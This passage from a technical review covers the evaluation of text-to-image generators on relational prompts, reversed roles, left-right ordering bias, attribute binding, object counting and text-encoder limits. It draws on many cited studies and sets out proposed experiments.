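Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, tried 14 deliberately difficult prompts and looked at ten images for each. Five of the prompts produced at least one fully correct image, but none produced ten. If a prompt gave an object a property, the property usually appeared somewhere in the picture, though not always on the right object. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding opposite ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. DALL·E 2 drew a donkey, a cat, a rope and a many-legged creature every time, but no picture showed more than one of the relations correctly.

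Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used much shorter prompts and outside judges. They made 75 prompts by combining 15 basic relations, such as "in", "on", "pushing" and "helping", with randomly chosen pairs from a list of 12 objects and agents. DALL·E 2 generated 18 images for each prompt, and 169 people selected the ones that matched. On average, people accepted only 22% of the images. Average agreement for "touching" was 42%, but no relation was significantly above 40%.

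Results for "touching" varied widely between prompts. People accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" and 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana". Conwell and Ullman suggest that a child and a bowl in the same training picture are often touching, so the generator could succeed without representing the relation. Similarly, DALL·E 2 could draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon.

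Because the pairs were random, many prompts described scenes that hardly anyone photographs. The 22% may therefore reflect difficulty with relations, with unusual scenes, or with both.

### DALL·E 3 and reversed prompts

Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, gave DALL·E 3 the same 75 prompts, after changing 25 of them to satisfy its content filter. They also prevented GPT-4 from rewriting the prompts. Thirty people judged ten images per prompt. DALL·E 3 did better than DALL·E 2 on every relation, and agreement for "in", "on" and "near" rose from below 40% to above 80%.

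The researchers then swapped the nouns in 30 prompts, five for each of six relations, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Thirty-eight people judged the images, and average agreement over the 30 pairs fell significantly (t(29) = 3.668, p = 0.001). Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand experiments.

Agreement fell mainly for the asymmetric relations "on", "in" and "chasing". It hardly changed for "near" and "touching", which are symmetric. A cup near a box is also a box near a cup, so the reversed prompt describes the same scene. The new wording alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the fall.

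"Helping" is asymmetric but also hardly changed, perhaps because viewers can see either figure as the helper. Conwell and Ullman had already suspected that people interpret pictures of helping generously. "In" is also an imperfect test, because reversing "a teacup in a bowl" gives "a bowl in a teacup", which requires unusual sizes as well as swapped roles.

Fu and colleagues also inspected the reversed-prompt images that fewer than 20% of the judges had accepted. Nearly all the errors were wrong relations or swapped roles. The images usually included both the rabbit and the tiger.

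To test whether rarity could explain the results, the researchers used the language model GPT-3 to estimate how likely each prompt was as a piece of text. The rank correlation between a prompt's likelihood and the agreement on its images was 0.09. They read this statistically significant result as consistent with unlikely prompts being rare in the training data, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks.

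The measure is also a poor test of the explanation, because the word "iguana" makes a sentence less likely regardless of who is chasing whom, and because the rarity of the requested scene may matter less than how common the reversed scene is.

Finally, they tried 60 prompts with three objects and two relations, such as "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder". Agreement was low for most combinations. It was bound to fall somewhat with two relations, since a generator that gets each relation right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time.

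### Changing only the word order

A high average score can hide a failure to respond to word order. If a generator draws a cat chasing a mouse for both versions of the prompt, it gets full marks for one and partial credit for the other. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, therefore measured whether the pictures change when the meaning does. For two sentences T and T′ and the images I and I′ made from them, they calculated

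γ = |S(T, I′) − S(T, I)| + |S(T′, I′) − S(T′, I)|

where S is a score for how well an image matches a sentence, with up to 0.5 for the objects and up to 0.5 for the relations. They calculated γ once for a reordering that changes the meaning and once for a rewording that keeps it. The final score, κ, is the first value minus the second.

Suppose a generator draws both chases correctly. Each image scores 1 with its own sentence and 0.5 with the other, so γ is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the reworded prompt "a mouse being chased by a cat" leaves the picture unchanged, the second γ is 0 and κ is 1. A generator that always draws the usual chase gets a κ of 0.

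The two best of 13 generators, CogView3-Plus and Ideogram 2, reached a κ of about 0.2, although their average match scores were about 0.8. Zhu and colleagues selected difficult sentences for the test, so the generators would score higher on ordinary prompts. Language models did the scoring, and their κ scores correlated only moderately with people's, at 0.54 or less.

A smaller experiment is easier to interpret. Zhu and colleagues generated 30 images for "a dog chasing a cat" and 30 for the reverse. Both events happen in real life. They counted an image as a chase only if both animals were running in the same direction with the chaser behind.

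| Generator and prompt | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog | No proper chase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3, "a dog chasing a cat" | 21 | 1 | 8 |
| DALL·E 3, "a cat chasing a dog" | 9 | 4 | 17 |
| CogView3-Plus, "a dog chasing a cat" | 8 | 0 | 22 |
| CogView3-Plus, "a cat chasing a dog" | 18 | 0 | 12 |

DALL·E 3 correctly drew a dog chasing a cat in 21 of 30 images, but a cat chasing a dog in only 4. Its most common failure on the reversed prompt was to draw no chase. Whenever CogView3-Plus drew a chase, the dog was the chaser, whichever animal the prompt named first.

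Zhu and colleagues then tested whether balanced training data would solve the problem. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) on equal numbers of images for the two directions of a chase, with 80 images in total for mice and cats and 160 for dogs and cats. DALL·E 3 could not generate proper pictures of a mouse chasing a cat, so designers edited or composed them. The table combines both directions, so each figure is out of 60 images.

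| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Correct before | Correct after | Roles swapped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and cat | Mouse and cat | 2 | 24 | 6 |
| Mouse and cat | Bull and man | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Mouse and cat | Hippo and elephant | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog and cat | Mouse and cat | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Dog and cat | Bull and man | 3 | 9 | 12 |

Fine-tuning helped considerably with the pair in the training images but little with new pairs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the generator's main problem is understanding the relation, not imbalanced data. The last column supports this conclusion. The fine-tuned models drew 58 recognisable chases between new pairs and got the roles right in 26, about what chance would give. They had learned something about how a chase looks, but apparently not how the prompt determines who chases whom.

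However, the experiment does not rule out data imbalance. A balanced set of 160 images does not correct any imbalance in the enormous collection that SDXL had already learned from. SDXL could also barely draw a chase in either direction before fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to stronger generators.

### Word order as a rule for left and right

Word order does affect the picture, but often in the wrong way, as generators tend to put whatever the prompt mentions first on the left. *Order Is Not Layout* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine generators with prompts such as "a cat is standing and a dog is standing", which leave the arrangement open. The first-mentioned animal, person or object was on the left in 76% of SDXL's usable pictures and 96% of Qwen-Image's, with the other seven generators in between.

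The generators tend to follow the order of mention even when this makes the picture wrong. A clock face, for example, has the 9 on the left and the 3 on the right. With prompts of this kind, the generators got the sides right 80% to 94% of the time when the order of mention matched the correct layout, but only 14% to 28% of the time when the researchers reversed the order.

Captions are probably the source. In two large collections of web images, the thing a caption mentioned first was on the left in 89% and 87% of the pictures with a clear left and right. This is purely a surface statistic, since it links word order to position on the flat picture and involves nothing about the scene.

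The rule takes effect almost immediately. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took 500 cases in which FLUX.1-dev had followed the order of mention, and swapped the names partway through generation. Swapping them after one denoising step changed the layout in about a quarter of cases, compared with about 2% after five steps. Starting with a neutral prompt such as "two people in a park" and switching to the full prompt at the second step removed most of the bias.

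It was also fairly easy to reduce with training. The researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on about 2,000 caption-image pairs, in which each caption appeared with both a picture and its mirror image. Accuracy on prompts with the misleading order rose from 25% to 49%.

This bias complicates tests of roles. If a generator given "a mouse chasing a cat" puts the mouse on the left, the mouse is the chaser only if both animals are running to the right. A judge who checks only positions could mistake the bias for an understanding of the chase. The bias also makes it less likely that roles are reversed because the generator loses word order completely, since a generator that arranges objects by order of mention must retain some of it.

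### Attribute binding in current generators

Generators have become much better at following simple prompts about a few objects. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) note in *GenOlympiad* that scores on GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, have risen from 0.61 to about 0.90. But GenEval tests counting and relations as well as colours, so the rise does not show how much attribute binding has improved.

In the 2024 tests by Zhu and colleagues, colour was easier than relations. Ideogram 2 had a κ of 0.37 when a reordering swapped colours, but only 0.07 on average for relations. One reason may be that once the generator has assigned a region to the cube, it can make that region red regardless of the ball. To show a chase, it has to coordinate the direction, pose and distance of two regions. A network could therefore succeed with colours even if it had little more than a flat plan of labelled regions.

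Binding actions to subjects is a harder test, but some newer systems do well on it when given a starting image. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave editing models an image of two subjects, such as a cat and a dog, and an instruction assigning an action to each. Nano Banana matched the actions to the right subjects 96% of the time when the instruction mentioned the left-hand subject first, and 92% when it mentioned the right-hand one first. GPT-Image did so 94% and 80% of the time. The starting image already shows where each subject is, so the model has less to work out than it would from a prompt alone.

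Fu and colleagues connect failures in scenes with several objects to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem. If a system uses the same internal resources to represent "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball", it needs some further mechanism to record which colour belongs to which object. The same applies to roles such as "chaser" and "chased". The better results for colours suggest that generators have some such mechanism for simple properties, but it may not extend to roles.

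### When the usual scene outweighs the prompt

A role reversal does not have to mean that the generator ignores roles. It may have learned both scenes but find one of them far more probable. Suppose that, among training images of cats and mice in a chase, the cat is the chaser 100 times as often as the mouse. Suppose also that the words "a mouse chasing a cat" are 20 times as likely to accompany a picture of that scene as a picture of the usual one. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

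odds of the usual scene = 100 × 1/20 = 5

The usual scene is still five times as probable, so the generator draws it in about 83% of its pictures of a chase. The generator represented the roles in the prompt and correctly used them as evidence, but the evidence was too weak to outweigh its prior, meaning how probable each scene is without the prompt. A strong prior can therefore cause errors even when the generator represents the scenes well.

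Classifier-free guidance should make this less likely. In an idealised account, guidance of strength ω raises the prompt's ratio to the power 1 + ω. At ω = 1, the ratio of 20 becomes 400, and the odds become 4 to 1 that the mouse is the chaser. The guidance setting of 7.5 often used with Stable Diffusion corresponds to 1 + ω, so any ratio above about 1.85 would overcome a prior of 100 to 1. Real guidance follows this rule only approximately, but a strongly guided generator that still draws the usual scene probably gets very little information about roles from the prompt.

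When DALL·E 3 drew a chase, the odds that the dog was the chaser were 21 to 1 if the prompt asked for a dog chasing a cat and 9 to 4 if it asked for the reverse. If the wording shifts the odds equally in both directions, the model's prior favored the dog by about 7 to 1, and the prompt shifted those odds by a factor of about 3. This estimate is very uncertain because only one picture for the first prompt had the roles swapped. Still, the prompt seems to have influenced who chased whom, though not enough to overcome the prior. The counts for CogView3-Plus show no such influence.

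Malakouti and Kovashka argue for the prior explanation more generally. They tested five generators on ten actions in their usual and reversed directions, including a horse riding an astronaut. An automatic judge scored how well each picture matched the prompt and its reverse. When the prompt was unusual, pictures from every generator scored higher against the reverse, by 16 points out of 100 for DALL·E 3 and 23 for SDXL. The judge may have exaggerated this bias, since it could also have learned to give familiar sentences higher scores.

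Their most important observation is that generators fail at "mouse chasing cat" but manage "mouse chasing boy". Both scenes are rare, but only the first has a common reverse, "cat chasing mouse". A strong prior toward that common scene would explain the difference, while a general inability to make a mouse the chaser would not. However, they illustrate the failure with example pictures and don't measure how often it happens.

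They also fine-tuned SDXL on such intermediate scenes, including a mouse chasing a boy and a girl chasing a cat. The average bias towards the reverse fell from 23 points to 8, and people preferred the new pictures to SDXL's in 69% of comparisons. But the match with the requested sentence rose only from 56.6 to 57.9. Most of the drop in bias came from a weaker match with the usual scene, so the fine-tuned model had partly unlearned the usual chase without becoming much better at the unusual one.

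Priors also override prompts that involve no swapped roles. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that a request for a butterfly in a beehive often produces a butterfly on a flower. When the prompt was a woman writing with a dart, the attention maps for "writing" and "dart" covered the same area around her hand, but "writing" dominated and the generator drew a pen.

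Their solution is to change the prompt during generation. A prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday normally produced a night scene with a moon. When the researchers began with a dog and a bird at midday and later switched to the wolf and the bat, they got the daytime scene. The generator could evidently draw the unusual combination once the first prompt had fixed the layout. This method would be less informative about roles. Starting with a cat chasing a mouse and then swapping the animals' names might produce the right picture even if the generator never determines who is chasing whom.

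Current generators have trouble with scenes that contradict common sense. *GenOlympiad*, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, tests this with prompts such as one for a football team celebrating its defeat. On this part of the benchmark, Nano Banana Pro met every requirement in 27.8% of the scored tasks and GPT-Image-2.5 in 23.0%. The researchers set out to write the hardest prompts they could, so these rates are not typical.

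When a language model rewrote the prompts in more detail, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0%. The image generator was the same, so it could draw some scenes it had failed to draw from the original wording. *Seeing vs. Believing* (2026), a test of how AI systems interpret unusual pictures, took a similar approach to role reversals, using a language model to expand each reversed sentence into a highly detailed description for Gemini's image generator. The added detail may make it clearer that the unusual scene is intended, but it can also replace the relation with instructions about position and pose. A generator may follow those instructions without representing a relation such as chasing.

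### Telling a strong prior from missing roles

The simplest test uses pairs of animals in which neither is the usual chaser. A generator that represents roles should follow the prompt for these pairs, even if it does badly on cats and mice. A generator that doesn't represent roles should get the chaser right about half the time. Hippos and elephants come close to such a pair, and after fine-tuning, SDXL got the chaser right in 6 pictures and reversed the roles in 5. This favours the view that SDXL doesn't represent roles, but 11 pictures from one older generator are far too few to be conclusive.

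A more controlled version would train small generators on invented creatures, so that researchers could set the prior. Red creatures would chase blue ones as often as the reverse in one training set, and 10 or 100 times as often as the reverse in others. If the prior is the problem, errors should increase steadily with the imbalance and nearly disappear when the two directions are equally common. If the generator cannot use roles, errors should remain even with balanced data.

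Researchers could test an existing generator by using the same starting noise for both versions of a prompt and gradually increasing the guidance. If the network has even weak information about roles, stronger guidance should make the requested chaser more common. Otherwise, the choice of chaser should not depend on the prompt at any guidance strength. The researchers would also have to flip the images or balance the layouts so that the left-to-right rule did not look like a response to roles.

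These tests examine only the pictures, so they can't show where the failure occurs. Researchers could train a probe to predict from the activations at each animal whether it is the chaser or the chased, using pictures in which the chaser is equally often on the left and on the right. Suppose the prompt asks for a mouse chasing a cat, but the picture shows the reverse. If the probe classifies the mouse as the chaser early in generation and the cat as the chaser later, the prior probably overrode the prompt during generation. If it classifies the cat as the chaser from the start, the prompt's roles may never have reached the image network. If the generator uses this role information to compose the scene, editing the activations to change the early classification should reverse the chase, including the animals' poses and gaze direction.

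## Counting objects

A request for seven cups tests scene structure in two ways. The generator has to keep each cup separate from its neighbours, even if they all look alike, and it has to produce exactly seven. A small region of the picture can show that a cup is whole and stands on a shelf, but not how many cups there are in total.

Suppose a generator draws a row of identical cups and checks each part of it against training images through a window two cups wide. A row of six contains only three kinds of window: shelf then cup, cup then cup, and cup then shelf. A row of seven contains the same three, so both rows pass the check. If each cup has an 80% chance of being followed by another, rows will average five cups, but only 8% will have exactly five.

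The word "seven" reaches every region through cross-attention, but it doesn't indicate which cup is the last. It could still help by affecting the size of the cups. If rows of cups usually fill the frame in training pictures, the generator could learn to make each cup a seventh of the picture's width, which would produce the right total without counting. This works best for small numbers, because each added cup changes the spacing more. In a picture 840 pixels wide, going from two cups to three reduces the spacing from 420 pixels to 280, but going from 20 to 21 reduces it only from 42 to 40. A generator without a list of objects might therefore get small numbers right but only approximate larger ones.

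### Accuracy by number

In *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked generators for pictures of one to ten objects of a single kind and had people count the objects. The table gives the percentage of pictures with the right number, based on 80 pictures for each number from one to five and 40 for each from six to ten.

| Generator | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
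|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 93 | 71 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 13 |
| FLUX.1-pro | 95 | 83 | 76 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rewarded for small counts | 100 | 98 | 95 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 8 | 3 | 5 |

GPT-4o and FLUX.1-pro were much better at generating nine objects than ten, perhaps because nine objects fit a 3 × 3 grid. If so, they had learned what a familiar arrangement looks like rather than how to count to nine. The third generator had extra training that rewarded correct small counts, and its accuracy fell from 95% at four objects to 3% at seven.

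Newer generators usually draw the right number of objects when the number is small. *GenEval*'s counting test goes up to four objects, and *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports scores on it of 39% for SDXL, 79% for FLUX.1-dev, 89% for Qwen-Image and 94% for an improved system built on Qwen-Image. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes by the benchmark's object detector. *EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely, used GPT-5.5 to recheck 41 pictures that the detector had marked as miscounts, and GPT-5.5 rated 35 of them correct.

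Image generators still struggle to produce large numbers of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) scored requests for up to 100 objects by subtracting the relative error from one, so 15 objects instead of 20 would score 0.75. FLUX.2-dev averaged 0.56 on requests for 1 to 25 objects of one kind and 0.08 on requests for 76 to 100. The second figure is unreliable because the people who checked the counts often disagreed when there were that many objects.

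Scores of this kind also don't show whether a generator is following the requested number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, calculate that a generator that always drew 16 objects would have an average relative error of 27% on their requests for more than ten objects, lower than that of a generator that roughly followed each number. They therefore made two requests for different numbers of objects with the same starting noise and checked whether the larger request produced more objects. Excluding ties, a generator that ignored the number would pass half the time. People counted the objects, which were of 16 kinds.

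| Generator | Larger request gave more, 2–8 | Larger request gave more, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

A simulated generator that aimed for the right number but typically missed by about a third scored 72% to 80% in the middle column. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image are in that range, though the estimates are uncertain because they cover only 16 kinds of object. FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium essentially stop responding to the requested number soon after it passes ten.

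### Data, model size and starting noise

Zhao and colleagues tested whether more data or a larger model would help. They pasted 1 to 50 copies of a line drawing onto grey backgrounds, so that every count was exact. They then fine-tuned three generators, with 2.5, 8 and 12 billion parameters, on up to 500,000 of these pictures. The generators still drew exactly the requested number of objects less than 23% of the time. For FLUX.1-dev, the largest of the three, training on 1,000 pictures reduced the average error from 13.8 objects to 4.3, but training on 500,000 left it at 4.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the limit is inherent in the diffusion architecture.

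That conclusion is too strong. Zhao and colleagues trained only small adapters, and other researchers have taught diffusion models to count to ten. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained small generators from scratch on renderings of one to ten spheres. With 2,000 pictures, the generators memorised the training set. With 10,000 or 50,000, they could no longer memorise it and counted badly, but with 100,000, a generator counted correctly about 96% of the time. The task was easy, though, because no sphere hid another and the generator received the number as a simple code instead of a sentence.

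On the smaller datasets, the training error kept falling while counting got worse, and the higher numbers failed first. The training error evidently depends little on whether a picture has nine spheres or ten. Counting improved greatly when Jeong and colleagues confined the spheres to fixed sectors of the picture. But they always filled the sectors in the same order, so a generator could handle each sector separately, without a total. For example, it could put a sphere in the sixth sector whenever the number was at least six.

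The starting noise also affects how many objects appear. Zhao and colleagues paired each of 100 noise samples with 3,000 prompts, using a fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev. When the prompts asked for 30 to 50 objects, each noise sample tended to produce its own characteristic number, and the objects appeared in nearly the same places whatever the prompt. The researchers then trained a version in which they weakened the noise inside a set of boxes, one for each object requested. Exact counting accuracy rose from 20.0% to 85.3%, but the program that placed the boxes did the counting.

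Yue and Vance found a different pattern in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Beyond about ten objects, the noise determined the composition but not the count. When the prompt asked for 25 objects instead of 12, much of the layout stayed the same. The count changed about as much as it would with new noise, but was as likely to fall as to rise. Replacing only the noise detail smaller than an eighth of the picture also preserved the layout, and changed the count two-thirds as much as changing the requested number did.

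This is roughly what would happen if the length of the row of cups depended on small chance variations at each gap. It also limits what researchers can infer from a layout that appears early in denoising, because the layout can assign part of the picture to cups without determining how many go there.

The number reaches the network, since a linear predictor could put large numbers in the right order 89% of the time from one of the text encoder's outputs. But Yue and Vance found no way to make the generator use this information reliably. Amplifying the effect of the number word didn't help, and neither did fine-tuning on crowds with correct counts, at least when people did the counting.

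Lack of space is another possible explanation. Wadhwa and colleagues imagine a picture with M places for objects. If a generator puts n objects in places at random, some will land on top of each other and merge, and the expected loss is about

n(n − 1) / 2M

If objects are placed at random in 100 places and merge when they share one, ten objects lose about 0.5 on average and 30 lose about 4. A grid should reduce this loss by keeping objects apart, and prompts that asked for a grid scored higher (0.45) than prompts for a random arrangement (0.32). But merging can't be the main problem in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. After Yue and Vance fine-tuned it on crowds with shuffled number labels, it drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25, so it could draw enough separate objects but did not match the number requested.

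The generator could also draw a large number of objects when its starting image already contained them. Yue and Vance made a grid with the right number of objects, covered it in heavy noise and let the generator finish the picture. People found exactly the right number in 59% of the results, compared with 4% for ordinary prompts.

### Separating one object from the next

A generator might represent each object separately without representing the total. *Make It Count* (Binyamin, Tewel et al., 2024) looked for activations in SDXL that differ between identical objects. In a picture of several kittens, most layers had similar activations for all of them, but one self-attention layer had distinct activations for each kitten, most clearly from the middle of denoising onwards.

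Their method, CountGen, turns this into a counter:

1. It stops generation halfway and uses cross-attention to find the area that belongs to the word "kitten".
2. It groups the activations in that area into clusters, one for each kitten, and counts the clusters.
3. If there are too many, it removes the smallest. If there are too few, a second network adds new outlines that suit the arrangement, such as a sixth kitten at the end of a row.
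4. It generates the picture again, guided by the corrected outlines.

On 200 prompts for two to ten objects, this raised accuracy, as judged by people, from 26% to 54%. The clusters must therefore match real objects fairly often. But the activations might differ between two kittens only because the kittens are in different places. A useful control would compare one long bench with two short benches that touch and together cover the same area. Activations that track objects should form one cluster for the long bench and two for the short ones.

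The timing also makes it unclear whether these activations determine how many kittens SDXL draws. In the older Stable Diffusion model that Tinaz and colleagues studied, the composition was already fixed by the middle of denoising. If SDXL is similar, its activations distinguish separate objects most clearly when it is too late to add another. CountGen's own program compares the total with the prompt and starts again, but SDXL may not have such a step.

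### Counting objects in a given picture

Recognising how many objects are in a picture is a different task from drawing that many. Zhao and colleagues tested recognition by adding noise to pictures of rabbits and having FLUX.1-dev predict the noise with the prompt "a photo of k rabbits", for every k from 1 to 50. They took the k with the smallest error as the model's answer. Before fine-tuning, the answers clustered around 14 for smaller groups and 30 for larger ones, as if the model distinguished only "few" from "many". Fine-tuning made the answers more precise mainly for counts below ten.

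Di and colleagues tested recognition without using number words. In ProbeGen, they asked generators to put a small red dot on every object of a named kind in a picture and change nothing else. A program then counted the new round red spots. The researchers compared the generators with CountGD++, a specialist counting network, and with language models that were shown the picture and answered with a number.

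The table gives the average error and the RMSE, both measured in number of objects. The RMSE is more sensitive to occasional large mistakes. A system that is off by 40 on one picture in ten and right on the rest has an average error of 4 but an RMSE of 12.6.

| System | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (language model) | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (language model) | 6.7 | 19.9 |
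| GPT-5.4 (language model) | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| Nano Banana 2 (generator) | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro (generator) | 7.6 | 15.6 |
| GPT-Image-2 (generator) | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| CountGD++ (specialist) | 16.7 | 46.7 |

The three generators made fewer very large mistakes than the language models and beat the specialist on both measures. Di and colleagues attribute the specialist's poor result to unfamiliar kinds of object. Four other generators, including FLUX.2-dev, could not follow the instruction. This failure is as hard to interpret as a failed request for a depth map.

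The good results are evidence that some generators can find separate objects in a picture, but not that they can represent a total, because a generator can place each dot by looking only at the area around it, and the program counts the dots. The scoring uses the number of dots but not their positions, so a missed cup and a stray dot cancel out. But dots that merge in a dense crowd lower the count even if the generator found every object.

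A generator could therefore be good at marking separate objects but bad at producing a requested number of them, because it would have no way to compare their total with the prompt.

### Which counting errors bear on a scene model

An image with the wrong number of objects can still show a coherent scene, as can one that reverses the roles in the prompt. A generator that draws 19 cups when asked for 23 could still represent the position and shape of all 19. Large miscounts therefore strongly suggest that the generator doesn't control the total, but they are weak evidence against a scene model.

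People don't picture exactly 23 objects at a glance either. Zhao and colleagues note that human counts above four become unreliable without deliberate effort. A person drawing cups can count them one at a time, but a diffusion model works on the whole picture at every step.

Few training captions contain large numbers. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) reports that training examples with the numbers two to six greatly outnumber those with higher numbers. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 was better at numbers that appear more often in captions, although this imbalance mattered little in their own experiments once the dataset was large enough.

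Errors with two, three or four clearly separate objects are more informative. Captions often mention these numbers, people recognise them immediately, and any list of the objects in a scene would distinguish them. A generator that often drew three cups when asked for two would either lack such a list or fail to match it to a very simple prompt. The best generators now rarely make this mistake, but this is only weak evidence for a scene model, because they could succeed by learning the usual size and arrangement of, say, three apples. Irregular groups of objects that differ in size and partly hide one another would be a harder test.

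Counts are most useful when the scene itself determines the correct number. Trousers have two legs, so the three-legged trousers from Kamb and Ganguli's small networks are counting errors that a misunderstood prompt can't explain. Researchers could also ask for a row of cups, without specifying a number, in front of a mirror large enough to reflect them all. If a generator draws the cups and their reflections from one list of objects, the two totals should match however long the row is. If it only matches each region to its surroundings, the totals should disagree more often as the row gets longer.

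## Errors that come from the text encoder

When a picture doesn't match its prompt, the fault may lie in the image network or in the text encoder. If the encoder turns "a mouse chasing a cat" into almost the same vectors as "a cat chasing a mouse", a picture of a cat chasing a mouse may accurately depict everything the image network received. The error would then provide very little evidence about whether that network represents scenes.

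### How an encoder can lose word order

A very simple text encoder could assign each word a fixed vector and add the vectors. If "cat" is (1, 0, 0), "chasing" is (0, 1, 0) and "mouse" is (0, 0, 1), then "cat chasing mouse" and "mouse chasing cat" both become (1, 1, 1), so an image network given only this vector could not tell which phrase it came from.

A slightly better encoder might make the first noun 10% stronger. The usual chase becomes (1.1, 1, 1) and the reverse (1, 1, 1.1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, is

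(1.1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1.1) / (1.1² + 1² + 1²) = 3.2/3.21 ≈ 0.997

The roles can still be recovered, since the first number minus the third is 0.1 for one sentence and −0.1 for the other. But the image network has to learn that this tiny difference matters, and few of its training pictures show mice chasing cats.

Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text encoder, whose training rarely required it to preserve word order. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions within large batches. If only one picture in a batch shows a cat and a mouse, those two words are enough to find its caption.

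Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, showed that this shortcut works. When they shuffled the words of the captions in standard matching tests, most models lost little accuracy. They then had the models choose the right caption for a picture from pairs such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Guessing would score 50%. CLIP scored 56% on spatial relations, 61% on verbs and 62% on which property belonged to which object. Another model, BLIP, scored 88% on properties but only 56% on verbs. Extra training with reordered captions as wrong answers improved CLIP considerably. They suggested that CLIP's insensitivity to word order might explain why image generators built on it had trouble with relations.

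These tests compare text with pictures, so failures could also come from the image encoder or the comparison itself. *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models* (2023) isolated the text encoder by training a model to reconstruct captions from the single vector CLIP produces for each one. The reconstructions were poor for captions that depended more on word order, and for counts and negation.

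*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that CLIP's text vectors do contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP was right only 50% to 56% of the time when matching a picture of two coloured objects to either the correct caption or one with the colours swapped. Yet a linear probe could read a named object's colour from the text vector almost perfectly, even for combinations it had not trained on. Guessing the colour would be right 12% to 25% of the time, depending on the dataset.

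That comparison is too generous, because a probe also scored 85% on an encoder that the researchers had trained to ignore which colour went with which object. Their stronger evidence is that a single linear transformation of the text vectors made CLIP much better at matching colours to objects, so the vectors must already have contained that information. An image network trained on CLIP's vectors could learn a similar transformation. The researchers did not test spatial relations.

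### One vector or many

How much these results matter for a generator depends on which of CLIP's outputs the generator uses. DALL·E 2 draws the whole picture from a single CLIP vector, which another network predicts from the prompt. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced DALL·E 2, reports that it was worse than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI generator, at drawing a red cube on top of a blue one. The suspected cause was that the CLIP vector does not explicitly record which properties belong to which object.

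An experiment in the same paper supports this. Instead of a prompt, the researchers gave DALL·E 2 CLIP's vector for an existing picture and had it redraw the picture. The new version often swapped the colours of two objects, and in one example it got their relative sizes wrong. Since the experiment used no text, the error came from the vector or from the network that drew from it. *StyleGAN-T* (2023), which describes a GAN that also relies on CLIP, reports similar trouble binding attributes to objects. Because the two image networks were so different, this points to CLIP.

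Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each word. *Magnet* (2024) explains that in CLIP's text encoder each word can take in information only from the words to its left. The vector for "cat" is therefore the same in "a cat chasing a mouse" as in "a cat sleeping on a mat". Only the vectors for the later words, and for the end marker and padding that follow the sentence, can carry anything about the chase. *Magnet* also reports that removing the colour from the end marker and padding, while leaving it in the object's own vector, significantly changed the colours in the pictures. A generator that picks up "red" from a marker shared by the whole sentence could easily paint the wrong object red.

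### Larger encoders

The best-known evidence that encoders limited early generators comes from Google's Imagen, which used T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) found in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* that enlarging the text encoder improved the pictures much more than enlarging the image network. People also preferred pictures made with T5-XXL to those made with CLIP in all 11 categories of a set of difficult prompts.

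The finding about size is weaker evidence about roles than it appears. Saharia and colleagues measured most such effects with automatic scores, and they used CLIP to score how well a picture matched its prompt, though CLIP hardly distinguishes a reversed chase from the usual one. Human judges compared pictures made with T5-XXL and with CLIP, but T5-XXL was also a much larger network.

Developers have since moved to language models and vision-language models. Black Forest Labs (2025) paired FLUX.2 with a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral. *Lens* (2026) compared four versions of a small generator that differed only in the encoder, and its developers chose OpenAI's GPT-OSS. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes an open generator that uses Qwen3-VL-8B and notes that the makers of Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-2 have disclosed little about how those systems work.

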